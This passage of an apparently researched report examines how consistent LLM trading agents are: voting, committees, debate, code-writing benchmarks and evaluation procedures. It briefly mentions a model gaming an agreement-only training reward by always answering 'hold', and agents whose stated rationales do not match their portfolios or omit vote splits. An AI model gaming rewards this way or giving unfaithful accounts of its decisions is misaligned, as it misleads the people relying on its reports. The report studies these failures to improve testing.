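|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| 55% | 59% | 49.5% | 48% |

Voting helps least on close decisions, which are also the most likely to flip between runs. If a single run gives the agent's more common answer 80% of the time, a majority vote over five runs gives that answer about 94% of the time. If a single run gives it only 55% of the time, the vote needs about 245 runs to reach the same 94%.

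With three labels, a vote can also tie. If each call has a 50% chance of hold and a 25% chance each of buy and sell, five calls split 2–2–1 about 29% of the time. A builder who settles every tie with "hold" gets a steadier agent partly because it trades less.

The Bitcoin test offers only a rough check of the formula on real models, because the two sequences that Zhang and colleagues built for each model by combining five runs used different temperature settings. For both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, these sequences matched more often than single runs did. As the formula predicts, much more disagreement remained in the less repeatable model, Gemini 3 Pro, whose sequences differed on 45% of days, compared with 7% for GPT-5.2.

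The formula also assumes that the calls are independent. At a temperature of zero, the remaining variation comes largely from the server's load, so five calls sent together may all get the same rounding errors and the same label, and would then amount to a single vote.

Voting returns the label the model gives most often, whether or not that label is sensible. If the model misreads Halden's 4% revenue growth as 14% on most calls, voting makes that mistake affect the final label more often. Voting also leaves the label sensitive to the prompt's wording, unless the builder rewords or reorders the prompt between calls so that the vote averages over those changes.

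Voting also makes it harder to give a faithful rationale. Suppose two of five calls return "hold" and three return "buy", one citing revenue, one momentum and one the imaginary 14%. Each rationale describes at most one call. An accurate account of the decision must report the 3–2 split, which an agent omits if it prints only the best-written "buy" rationale.

### When different models share a mistake

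A builder can send each vote to a different model, which helps if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 20% of decisions and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10%. If half of each model's errors instead fall on the same 10% of decisions, where all three are wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on about 13%. Adding more models can't bring that below 10%, because each new model makes the shared mistakes too.

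Shared errors are a problem in trading. A committee of the three models that Wang and Saxena tested would have sold unanimously on the fake press release. Models learn from much of the same text, and those in a committee often read the same news feed.

### TrustTrade: taking a vote on the facts

Several models can also vote on the evidence before any model chooses a label. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) have several models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4, independently write reports on a company's finances, market data, news and public sentiment. The system keeps claims that recur across the reports and gives less weight to the rest. One model then combines this evidence, and another makes the trade.

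Li and colleagues describe two ways of scoring agreement. In one, a model compares the reports and marks each claim as high or low confidence. The other uses a fixed calculation. Software splits each report into single claims and turns each claim into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two claims c and c′ containing the figures x and x′, the similarity is

s = λ cos(c, c′) + (1 − λ) exp(−|x − x′| / σ)

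The first term compares the meanings and the second compares the figures. λ sets their relative weight, and σ sets how quickly the score falls as the figures differ more.

Suppose three models report on Halden Tools. Two correctly give revenue growth as 4%, and one wrongly gives it as 14%. With λ at 0.5, σ at 1 percentage point and a meaning score of 0.95 for each pair, the two 4% claims have a similarity of 0.975 to each other and about 0.475 to the 14% claim. If the cut-off is 0.8, the software groups the two 4% claims together and puts the 14% claim in a group of its own. It then scores each group on the share of reports that support it and on how similar its claims are.

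This addresses hallucinated facts, provided the models invent different ones. If all three reports repeat a fake headline, it gets full support. The method can also discard the most useful fact, for example if only one of the three reports notices that most of Halden's growth came from a single order. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can suppress correct evidence that only a minority of reports contain.

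The test covered Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024. Adding the filter raised the average return from about 10% to 26%, but the largest fall from a previous peak also rose, from about 3% to 8%. Both figures grew by a factor of about 2.6, as they would if the agent had invested more of its money, so the result is weak evidence that the filter improved its decisions.

The paper also reports better "consistency", meaning agreement between the provisional decisions at each stage of the pipeline and the final trade. A system could score perfectly on this measure in every run and still buy in one run and sell in the next. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs on the same inputs, so the study can't show whether TrustTrade lowers the re-run flip rate.

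Part of the improvement may come from another component, a fixed program that computes trends and moving averages from past prices and gives the models a summary with a recommended action and position size. Adding this program raised agreement between stages above that of 19 human participants. If the models mostly copied the recommendation at each stage, that alone would raise agreement. Comparing the final trades with the program's recommendations would show how often this happened.

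In a live test from January 1 to February 18, 2026, where the models could not have remembered the outcome, Li and colleagues report higher returns and lower risk than with single models. But the test covered the same three shares over about 30 trading days, which is too little data to tell whether the method is better or was lucky. The best single model was also different for each share.

### Does debate help?

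*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate among agents with roles such as value investor, risk specialist and technical analyst. At the start of a quarter, each agent proposed a portfolio, criticised the others' proposals and revised its own. A judge model or a simple average produced the final portfolio, which the system held until the end of the quarter.

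GPT-5 scored each agent's reasoning from 0 to 1 on its logic, evidence, treatment of alternatives and causal claims. Across 210 runs, this score had almost no correlation with the portfolio's return (0.03). The scores varied little, with an average of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the test provides little evidence about how poor reasoning affects returns. It does show that a high score from a model judge does not predict a good return.

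Huang and colleagues also conclude that long debates can reduce returns even when reasoning scores stay high. The claim rests on this comparison:

| Setup | Scenarios | Return over the quarter | Return minus the S&P 500's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3 | +1.59% | −1.01 points |
| Average of several agents, no debate | 3 | +2.43% | −0.13 points |
| Three agents, two rounds | 3 | +2.46% | +0.04 points |
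| Four agents, five rounds | 2 | −0.27% | +0.14 points |

The long debate lost money, and its reasoning scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85. But it ran on only two of the three scenarios. The last column implies that the market fell by about 0.4% on average in those two, but rose by about 2.4% on average across all three. Relative to the market, the long debate did slightly better than the short one. The debates differed in the number of agents as well as rounds, so this comparison could not isolate the effect of length even with more data.

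The evidence that the agents gave up their own views is stronger. Over the five-round debate, their cash holdings rose from between 10% and 50% of their portfolios to between 55% and 61%. Every agent ended with more cash than any had proposed at the start, so they did not settle on a compromise. They may have moved towards cash because it is easy to defend in an argument.

This matters because a committee gains from disagreement. If agents make forecasts f_i of a value y, and f̄ is their average, then

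(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)²

The last term measures how much the forecasts differ. If two agents forecast returns of 2% and 6% and the actual return is 5%, their squared errors average 5, but their mean forecast of 4% has a squared error of only 1. The difference of 4 comes from their disagreement. If debate moves both agents to 2%, the squared error of the mean forecast rises to 9.

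Huang and colleagues tried to preserve disagreement by limiting how much a portfolio could change during revision. With two agents, this raised the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, by 0.14 (p = 0.028). With a third agent, the gain was 0.04 and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.53). They tested several interventions and measures, so the two-agent gain could also be due to chance.

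In a larger comparison of 35 scenarios, one agent with a basic prompt earned 4.29% a quarter, and the average of three agents with basic prompts earned 4.16%. A prompt that asked for causal reasoning raised the three-agent figure to 4.63%. The comparison did not include a single agent with the causal prompt, although one agent would be cheaper to run than three.

Extra roles can also add errors. When Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as judge, it added Johnson & Johnson to the portfolio in three of six runs, although the share was not on the list. In another setup that mixed GPT and Claude models, debate produced a more detailed record, but the researchers found that in ten of 17 runs the reasoning was coherent and the portfolio did not match it.

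### How much does a team vary between runs?

The best-known role-based design is *TradingAgents*, in which Xiao, Sun and colleagues modelled the analysts, researchers, trader and managers on a trading firm. OwnYourAI, a technology vendor, summarises an academic study in which researchers ran this system repeatedly on Google shares from May to July 2025. The summary and the study are both titled *Reproducibility in the TradingAgents Framework*.

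| Setup | Average return | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, temperature 1 | 18.1% | 9.0 points |
| GPT-4o, temperature 1 | 15.8% | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3 30B, temperature 0, fixed seed, most restrictive sampling | 28.2% | 0 |
| Buying and holding Google shares | 19.1% | 0 |

If the returns follow a bell curve, two runs at temperature 1 would differ by about 10 percentage points on average over only three months. A temperature of zero and a fixed seed reduced the variation, but the runs became identical only when the researchers also restricted the model to its most probable tokens.

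The identical runs earned 28.2%, about 1.1 standard deviations above Qwen's average at temperature 1. Someone who saw only that configuration would conclude the system was reliable and beat holding the shares. The summary labels the result cherry-picking.

The study varied the models and settings within one team design but had no single-model control, so it can't show whether the roles made the results more or less variable. Roles working in sequence probably make them more variable, because each step can pass random differences on to the next, whereas a vote over parallel calls can cancel them. If each of five steps has a 10% chance of changing in a way that affects the next, about 41% of runs will contain at least one such change.

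One of the extra roles, the risk manager, also seems to have been redundant. Li and colleagues tested a similar pipeline and dropped the role after finding that its decisions largely overlapped with the trader's and did not consistently improve either returns or risk control.

### Writing the rule once

*AlphaForgeBench*, a benchmark Zhang and colleagues built in response to unstable labels, takes the model out of the daily decision. The model receives a description of a strategy and writes a Python function that takes prices, trading volumes and indicators and returns a position for each day, either invested or in cash. A fixed program then runs the function on past data.

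For Halden Tools, the function might buy when the relative strength index falls below 30, sell when it rises above 70, and otherwise keep the current position. With the index at 71, it returns "sell" every time. The code is also a faithful account of the decision because it produced the label. Any comment or summary the model writes beside the code could still misdescribe it.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on 633 real-world strategies from sources such as brokers' reports and on 270 tasks they generated for the benchmark. Each model wrote five programs per task. The researchers ran the programs on Bitcoin, Ether and five large US shares from 2021 to the end of 2025, charging 0.1% per trade. More than 96% of the programs for the real-world strategies ran successfully.

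For the 270 generated tasks, the models wrote programs at temperatures of both 0 and 0.7. Averaged over all tasks, each model's Sharpe ratio differed by less than 0.008 between the two settings. The averages for each type of task reveal more variation:

| What the task specified | Gemini 3 Pro, temperature 0 | Gemini 3 Pro, temperature 0.7 | DeepSeek V3.2, temperature 0 | DeepSeek V3.2, temperature 0.7 |
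|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complete rule | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.559 |
| A rule with some settings missing | 0.604 | 0.632 | 0.401 | 0.406 |
| Only a goal | 0.734 | 0.705 | 0.329 | 0.304 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, a rise of 0.028 on the second type of task almost cancelled a fall of 0.029 on the third, so the overall averages were nearly identical. The averages for each type also combine many programs, and two sets of programs can have the same average Sharpe ratio and still buy on different days. These figures therefore don't support the paper's claim that temperature changed only the surface of the code.

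The results were steadiest when the model had the least to decide. With the complete rule in the prompt, the six models' scores at temperature zero ranged from 0.532 to 0.561, compared with 0.329 to 0.734 when the prompt gave only a goal. Much of the stability with the complete rule came from the person who wrote it.

Programs written by the same model for the same task also differed. On the real-world strategies, Zhang and colleagues report that the variation between the five programs was about a tenth of the variation between strategies. They apply this figure to the standard deviation in one passage and to the variance, its square, in another. The standard deviation between strategies was about 0.27 in Sharpe ratio, so the standard deviation between programs would be about 0.03 if the figure applies to standard deviations and about 0.09 if it applies to variances. At 0.09, the choice of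 program would matter more than the average gap between most of the models.

In the Halden example, suppose the model writes the function twice and chooses a selling threshold of 70 the first time and 75 the second. With the index at 71, the first program sells and the second does nothing. If the owner keeps using one saved program, the flip rate is zero, but asking the model for a new program every morning brings back much of the original problem.

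Writing code also tests a different skill from reading the day's evidence and choosing a label. The benchmark's functions received no news, so they could not react to Halden's results or to a takeover offer. A model might design good rules but misinterpret an earnings report, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues show that code makes a benchmark more repeatable, but not that it makes the same trading decisions more reliable.

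The model's memory of past prices remains a risk. A model that has read about Nvidia's rise after 2022 can write a rule that suits those years without mentioning Nvidia or a date. The code would be reproducible and easy to inspect, but its backtest would be misleading.

### Training for steadier answers

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, could reduce flips by widening the gap between the scores of the top two labels. In the earlier examples, two calls disagreed much less often when one label had a clear lead. But fine-tuning can also widen the gap in favour of the wrong label. If the training rewards only agreement between runs, a model that always returns hold gets a perfect score.

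The training goal therefore matters. *Trading-R1*, for example, rewards quotations and sources, which does not directly encourage the model to return the same label again. A developer would have to measure the flip rate before and after training, and check that the label still changes when important evidence does.

### Minimum holding periods

A minimum holding period stops an agent from buying one day and selling the next. It works reliably only if software enforces it, since instructions in the prompt did not fully stop the quick reversals that Zhang and colleagues report.

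The rule also saves on fees. At 0.1% per trade, an agent that can switch between Bitcoin and cash only every five days loses at most about 7% of its money to fees in a year, compared with the 31% calculated earlier for daily switching.

But the rule doesn't change the re-run flip rate, and it can make a single flip more costly. If one run buys on Monday and another holds, the first run must now keep its position for five days. Without the rule, it might have sold on Tuesday and matched the other run's position again.

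### Letting the agent abstain

An agent can also decline to trade when the model is unsure. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) argue that decisions based only on generated text are often worse than they could be, because the text doesn't show the probabilities the model assigned to the possible outputs. A reply of "buy" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

Where the service doesn't reveal these probabilities, repeated calls can estimate them. Suppose the choice is between buy and sell, and the agent trades only if at least four of five calls agree:

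| Chance that one call returns the usual label | Opposite trades, simple majority | Opposite trades, four of five required | One run trades and the other doesn't, four of five required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1% | 38% |
| 55% | 48% | 7% | 47% |

Requiring four of five votes nearly eliminates the most serious disagreement, in which one run buys and the other sells, but two runs then often differ on whether to trade at all. At 80%, two runs are more likely to differ under this rule than under a simple majority, because a 3–2 result now leads to no trade.

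When the model reasons before answering, repeated calls are also a safer measure of uncertainty than the label's probability. As the earlier example with "and" and "but" showed, that probability doesn't include the uncertainty in the reasoning. Neither measure would have helped with the fake press release, since the models sold every time.

### Running a fixed model locally

An owner who runs an open model on their own computer can keep the same model, software and settings indefinitely. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) ran a panel of trading agents this way, with a temperature of zero and software that prevents other requests from affecting a reply. Identical prompts returned identical replies in over 99.8% of calls across runs weeks apart.

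That is much stronger evidence of repeatability than the perfect scores of two small models in the tests by Khatchadourian and Franco. Those scores came from 16 runs per task, and 16 matches out of 16 are compatible with a true match rate as low as about 81%. Even at 99.8%, an agent that makes one call a day would have about a 39% chance of at least one different reply over 250 trading days, if the differences are independent. Many of those differences would change the wording but not the label.

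With a fixed local model, a tester can change one fact in the prompt and attribute almost any change in the label to that edit. This makes the other failures easier to study but doesn't correct them.

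## How should an evaluation be run to reveal these problems?

To reveal these problems, a tester has to call the agent many times on the same saved decisions, changing one thing at a time. Most published tests run an agent over a single market period and report its profit, which depends on the luck of that run and the direction of the market as well as the quality of the decisions.

### What published studies report

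Three reviews from 2026 examined how researchers test trading agents. Xia and colleagues surveyed 80 systems. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) coded 30 studies. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judged 18, leaving a study out of any question that did not apply to it. In the table, "in part" means that a study gave some information but not enough to meet the review's criterion. A dash means that the review has no separate count.

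| What the study reports | Xia and colleagues | Yao and Zheng | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs and how much they vary | – | – | 0 of 16 in full, 15 in part |
| Code, prompts, data and model versions | Graded on a separate scale | 7 of 30 in full, 11 in part | – |
| Dated inputs or test periods | 50 of 80 | 12 of 30 in full, 13 in part | 0 of 14 in full, 14 in part |
| Control for what the model remembers | – | – | 0 of 16 in full, 5 in part |
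| Trading costs | 47 of 80 | 0 of 30 in full, 14 in part | 0 of 14 in full, 7 in part |

None of the reviews counts how many studies repeated their runs. Xu and colleagues' criterion requires a study both to report at least three complete runs with the variation between them and to guard against picking the best-looking setup after the fact, so a study that repeats its runs can still fail. They mention five studies that repeated their runs. FinMem, for example, ran five trials but chose its risk setting by looking for the highest return in the test period, and repeating the winning setup doesn't correct for that choice.

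The number of studies that released their prompts is unknown too, because Yao and Zheng put code, prompts, data and model versions into one category. Their summary counts are also generous. They list 21 studies with a "clear" test on held-out data (data that the researchers did not use to develop the agent), but only 13 of these fully meet the criterion.

The reviews' findings can't be added together because the two smaller reviews share nine studies and sometimes differ on the same paper. Yao and Zheng found no treatment of trading costs in FinAgent or CryptoTrade, while Xu and colleagues found partial treatment in both, including a proportional fee in CryptoTrade.

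In the largest review, newer studies report trading costs far more often than older ones. Xia and colleagues found explicit trading costs in only 1 of the 19 studies from their first search, but in 46 of the 61 from their second, which began on March 10, 2026. Better reporting probably explains only part of the difference. The first search used several databases and the second only one, and the researchers coded the newer studies in a single pass without the later audit. Xu and colleagues found at least some cost information in half of their 14 relevant studies, nearly all of which date from before 2026.

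### Why one run misleads

Researchers have measured the variation between runs most thoroughly in software engineering. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on 500 programming problems, using two sets of agent software and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Results varied even at a temperature of zero. In one such setup, Qwen3-32B solved 19.8% of the problems in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

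Individual results varied much more than these totals suggest. One model solved 34.4% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points between runs. But it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on more than a third of the problems. The totals stayed fairly steady because chance successes and failures across the 500 problems largely cancelled out.

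A trading agent's return has less of this protection because its decisions are not independent. As the earlier example of a missed purchase showed, one different label can change what the agent owns for weeks. Across the repeated runs of TradingAgents, three-month returns had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose a tester wants to know whether one model earns more than another over the same three months. Let σ be the standard deviation of returns between runs, and δ the difference that the tester wants to be able to detect. The number of runs needed for each model is about

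n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good models would appear to differ one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of δ if it exists, at 80%. With σ at 10 points and δ at 5 points, the formula gives 63 runs of each model, or 126 in total. Totals in the coding experiment varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that only nine runs of each agent can detect a 2-point difference.

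The table shows roughly what a smaller trading test could detect when σ is 10 points.

| Runs of each model | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points |
| 5 | 18 points |
| 10 | 13 points |
| 63 | 5 points |

If one model is truly 5 points better and each runs once, the worse model will finish ahead about 36% of the time.

Choosing among setups makes the problem worse. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a researcher tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 setups five times. If all 12 are equally good and σ is again 10 points, the setup with the best average will look about 7 points better than it is. Reporting the best of the 60 individual runs instead would exaggerate performance by about 23 points. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the setup using one period and report its results on another, along with a list of everything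 tried.

### More runs do not add more market history

Even 63 runs of each model over one quarter show only which model did better in that quarter. If prices rose throughout, the winner may have just bought more often. As Xu and colleagues point out, repeated runs measure how much the agent varies on one path of prices but don't create new paths.

Suppose the true gap between two models changes from quarter to quarter with a standard deviation of τ. If the tester runs each model n times in each of m independent quarters, the variance of the estimated long-run gap is

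τ² / m + 2σ² / (nm)

More runs shrink only the second term. With τ at 8 points and σ at 10, the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, is as follows:

| Test | Runs of each model | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter, one run | 1 | 16.2 points |
| One quarter, 64 runs | 64 | 8.2 points |
| Eight quarters, eight runs in each | 64 | 3.3 points |

An unlimited number of runs in one quarter would lower the error only to 8 points. The tester would need about 20 quarters to detect a long-run gap of 5 points with 80% power, even if they knew each model's exact average return in every quarter.

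Few studies cover a period that long. Xu and colleagues found ten that used real prices and gave complete dates, and in eight of them the longest continuous test lasted less than a year.

### Twenty years instead of six months

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how two published agents perform when the period and the choice of shares change. They first re-ran FinMem from October 6, 2022 to April 10, 2023, a period in which it had reportedly done well.

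| Share | FinMem's published return | Re-run with GPT-4o mini | Re-run with GPT-4o | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +61.8% | +19.9% | +5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | +36.4% | +32.5% | +16.2% | +43.1% |
| Amazon | +4.9% | +2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | +23.3% | −7.1% | +12.8% | +21.2% |

The re-runs earned less than the published figure in all eight cases. The models, the trading costs or chance variation in a single run could each have contributed, and the table doesn't show the spread between repeated runs, which would help to separate these causes. Even so, anyone relying on the published figures would have expected much better results.

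The researchers then extended the test to the years 2004 to 2024, or as much of that period as each share had traded. On Tesla, FinMem earned an average of 42.2% a year and the other agent, FinAgent, 59.8%, compared with 37.8% for buying and holding. On Netflix, buying and holding earned more, at 23.9% a year, compared with 12.6% for FinMem and 16.8% for FinAgent. The agents had no clear lead on Amazon or Microsoft.

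All four companies are famous because they did well, so a test on them suffers from survivorship bias, the error of leaving out companies that failed. Li and colleagues therefore also picked shares by fixed rules from historical lists that included companies later removed from the market. The table shows average yearly returns for two of these rules, with the Sharpe ratio in brackets. ARIMA is a conventional statistical method that forecasts prices from past prices.

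| Method | Randomly chosen shares | Shares with strong past returns |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% (0.32) | 9.9% (0.38) |
| ARIMA | 6.9% (0.26) | 13.3% (0.54) |
| FinMem | −0.1% (−0.25) | 3.6% (0.03) |
| FinAgent | 4.5% (0.09) | 14.0% (0.10) |

FinAgent earned the highest return on shares with strong past returns, but its Sharpe ratio was well below that of buying and holding. A few very large gains could produce this pattern, because the figures are averages over many separate shares and periods. Li and colleagues also found that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. A six-month test could easily miss these errors.

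Cucuringu said in Mint that the apparent advantage of such strategies largely disappears in tests over longer periods and with more shares. He also said that larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones. The evidence on these two agents supports him, but both are early designs, and a current model might do better.

The study also doesn't resolve the memory problem. Li and colleagues gave the agents only inputs from before each decision, but GPT-4o's training data covered most of the years tested. If memory of those years helped the agents, their results without it would have been even weaker. But memory can also mislead a model, as the Allergan example showed, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

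### Backtests and live tests

A live test, like any test after the training cutoff, prevents this kind of leakage. It also uses the company's real name and the news as it arrives. But nobody can rerun the same day, so the tester gets one market period, usually a short one, and has to run several copies of the agent at once to learn how much they vary.

Testing many live agents doesn't replace repeated runs of the same agent or tests in different market periods. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 customer accounts in which Qwen3-235B traded real money for 21 days in early 2026, with about 100 agent calls per account per day. The customers set up their agents differently, so the accounts were not repeated runs of one agent. They also traded the same 12 cryptocurrency tokens during the same three weeks, so the results cover only one market period.

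A live test can be unrealistic in other ways. LiveTradeBench used new market data each day but simulated the trades. Xu and colleagues note that it left out fees and the spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell. DeepFund, another test on live data, also excluded transaction fees.

| | Backtest | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model remember the outcome? | Yes, for dates before its training cutoff | No |
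| Can the tester repeat the same period? | Yes | No, except by running copies side by side |
| How much market history does it cover? | Decades, if the data exist | Weeks or months |
| Are the trades realistic? | Only as far as the simulator is | Yes, if the agent places real orders |

The best way to study labels is to run a live test and then replay its inputs. During the test, the tester saves everything the agent reads, including search results. Afterwards, the tester can send those inputs to the same version of the model as often as needed. This makes the label repeatable in a test without leakage, but it doesn't show how the market would have responded to a different order.

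### One procedure for 100 decisions

The steps below combine the tests from the earlier sections. They assume an agent that makes one call per decision and a set of 100 saved decisions, each with its original label and rationale.

| Step | Failure it reveals | Statistic to report | Further calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze and log the inputs, settings and versions | Unnoticed changes to the model, ignored settings and errors in reading the label | Share of decisions with a complete record, and share of replies in the required format | 0 |
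| 2. Send each prompt ten more times | Labels that are not reproducible | Re-run flip rate and chance-corrected agreement | 1,000 |
| 3. Write four versions with different wording or order, and send each five times | Inconsistent labels | Disagreement between versions, minus the average re-run flip rate | 2,000 |
| 4. Check every claim in the original rationale | Hallucinated rationales and missing facts | Share of claims that fail, and share of rationales that omit an important fact | 0 |
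| 5. Remove the cited evidence, remove an uncited passage, and reverse the cited evidence, with ten calls for each edit | Unfaithful rationales | Change in each label's share of calls | 3,000 |
| 6. Blind the names and dates, then send only the name and date, with ten calls for each | Reliance on remembered outcomes | Change in label shares and accuracy, before and after the training cutoff | 2,000 |
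| 7. Compare the results with simple baselines | Profit that needed no model | Return above each baseline after costs, with a 95% interval | 0 |

The total is 8,000 calls, about as many as the earlier comparison of two models would take (126 runs with one call on each of about 63 trading days, or 7,938 calls). With a similar number of calls, the tester learns which of the failures an agent has, instead of only whether one model earned 5 points more than another in one quarter.

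The tester should pick the 100 decisions before seeing any labels and spread them over many companies and dates. Decisions from a hundred consecutive days of trading Halden Tools would mostly show how the agent handles one company in one kind of market. Some dates should fall after the model's training cutoff, because the comparison in step 6 requires them. Each saved prompt should state a fixed position, such as 200 shares and $5,000 in cash.

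**Logging.** For each run, Xue's test system, TradeArena, records what the agent observed, its signals and decisions, the risk checks, the orders and how they filled, the portfolio, and any changes to the agent's memory. For a language model, the log also needs the exact prompt, the raw reply, the model version, the temperature and the time of the call. If the agent searches for its own news, the tester should replay the saved search results in step 2. Repeating the step with live searches then shows how much variation they add.

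Xia and colleagues list trading rules that govern orders and positions, including position limits, trading halts in extreme markets, reporting of large trades and bans on manipulation. It is unclear whether any financial supervisor also requires firms to keep an agent's prompts or to validate its decisions by repeating them.

The tester should mix the calls for steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 together and send them in random order. If all the original prompts went out in the morning and all the edited ones in the afternoon, a change in server load or the vendor's software could look like an effect of the edit.

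**Measuring uncertainty.** A test that makes 8,000 calls on 100 decisions has a sample size of 100. Suppose 60 of the decisions always get the same label, and each of the other 40 is equally likely to get either of two labels. The re-run flip rate is then 20%. Its 95% interval is about 8 points either way with two calls per decision, and about 5 with ten. More calls per decision would hardly narrow it further, but more decisions would, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which decisions the tester happened to pick.

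**Rewording the prompt.** A person who hasn't seen the labels should confirm that the reworded prompts in step 3 mean the same as the original. One version might put the news before the prices, another list the labels as "sell, hold or buy", and a third replace "revenue grew" with "sales rose". Five calls on each version are enough to estimate its own flip rate, which the tester needs for the correction.

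The claim check in step 4 should use the rationale that came with the original label, not the best of the later ones. If 29 of 100 rationales contain a defect, the 95% confidence interval for the defect rate is about 20% to 38%, so the test can distinguish a careful agent from a careless one but can't rank two similar agents.

**Removing evidence.** In step 5, the tester should measure how often the new calls return the original logged label. The most common label from step 2 would be a poor substitute because it partly owes its lead to luck, so its share would tend to fall in the next ten calls even if the edit had no effect. If the original prompt returns the logged label on about 80% of calls, testing 100 decisions with ten calls per version gives an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of about 5 percentage points, assuming the edit affects most decisions similarly. An agent that answers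 "hold" to everything would pass steps 2 and 3, but the reversed version would expose it.

Before trusting step 6, the tester can check the blinding by asking a second model to name the company in each blinded prompt, which adds 100 calls. The version with only a name and a date is the memory probe described earlier. If the agent's accuracy on that version clearly falls after the training cutoff, its backtest results from before the cutoff are suspect.

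### Which baselines and which costs?

The baselines in step 7 should include holding the shares throughout, staying in cash, and one fixed rule such as following the 20-day trend. They need the same starting money, dates and costs as the agent. The tester should publish the interval around the difference in return between the agent and each baseline, even though it will usually be wide with only 100 decisions.

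Costs can reverse the ranking. Yao and Zheng tested a fixed scoring rule that stands in for a cautious trading agent on ten large US shares from January 2023 to June 2024:

| Cost per unit of trading | Scoring rule | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +147.1% | +120.0% |
| 0.10% | +130.7% | +120.0% |
| 0.25% | +108.1% | +120.0% |

A study that assumed free trading would report that the rule beat buying and holding by 27 points, while one that charged 0.25% would report from the same decisions that it trailed by 12 points. The rule contains no language model and no randomness, so the example isolates the effect of costs, though only for one set of shares in a rising market.

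The time and price at which an order fills matter too. If the Halden agent uses the closing price of $44.00 to decide, it normally can't also buy at that close, so a backtest should use a later price, such as the next morning's. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) offers a good way to check this by running twelve trading policies on identical prices under six sets of assumptions about how orders fill. A tester can do the same for a single agent using its saved labels, without new model calls, unless a different fill would have changed what the agent read before its next decision.
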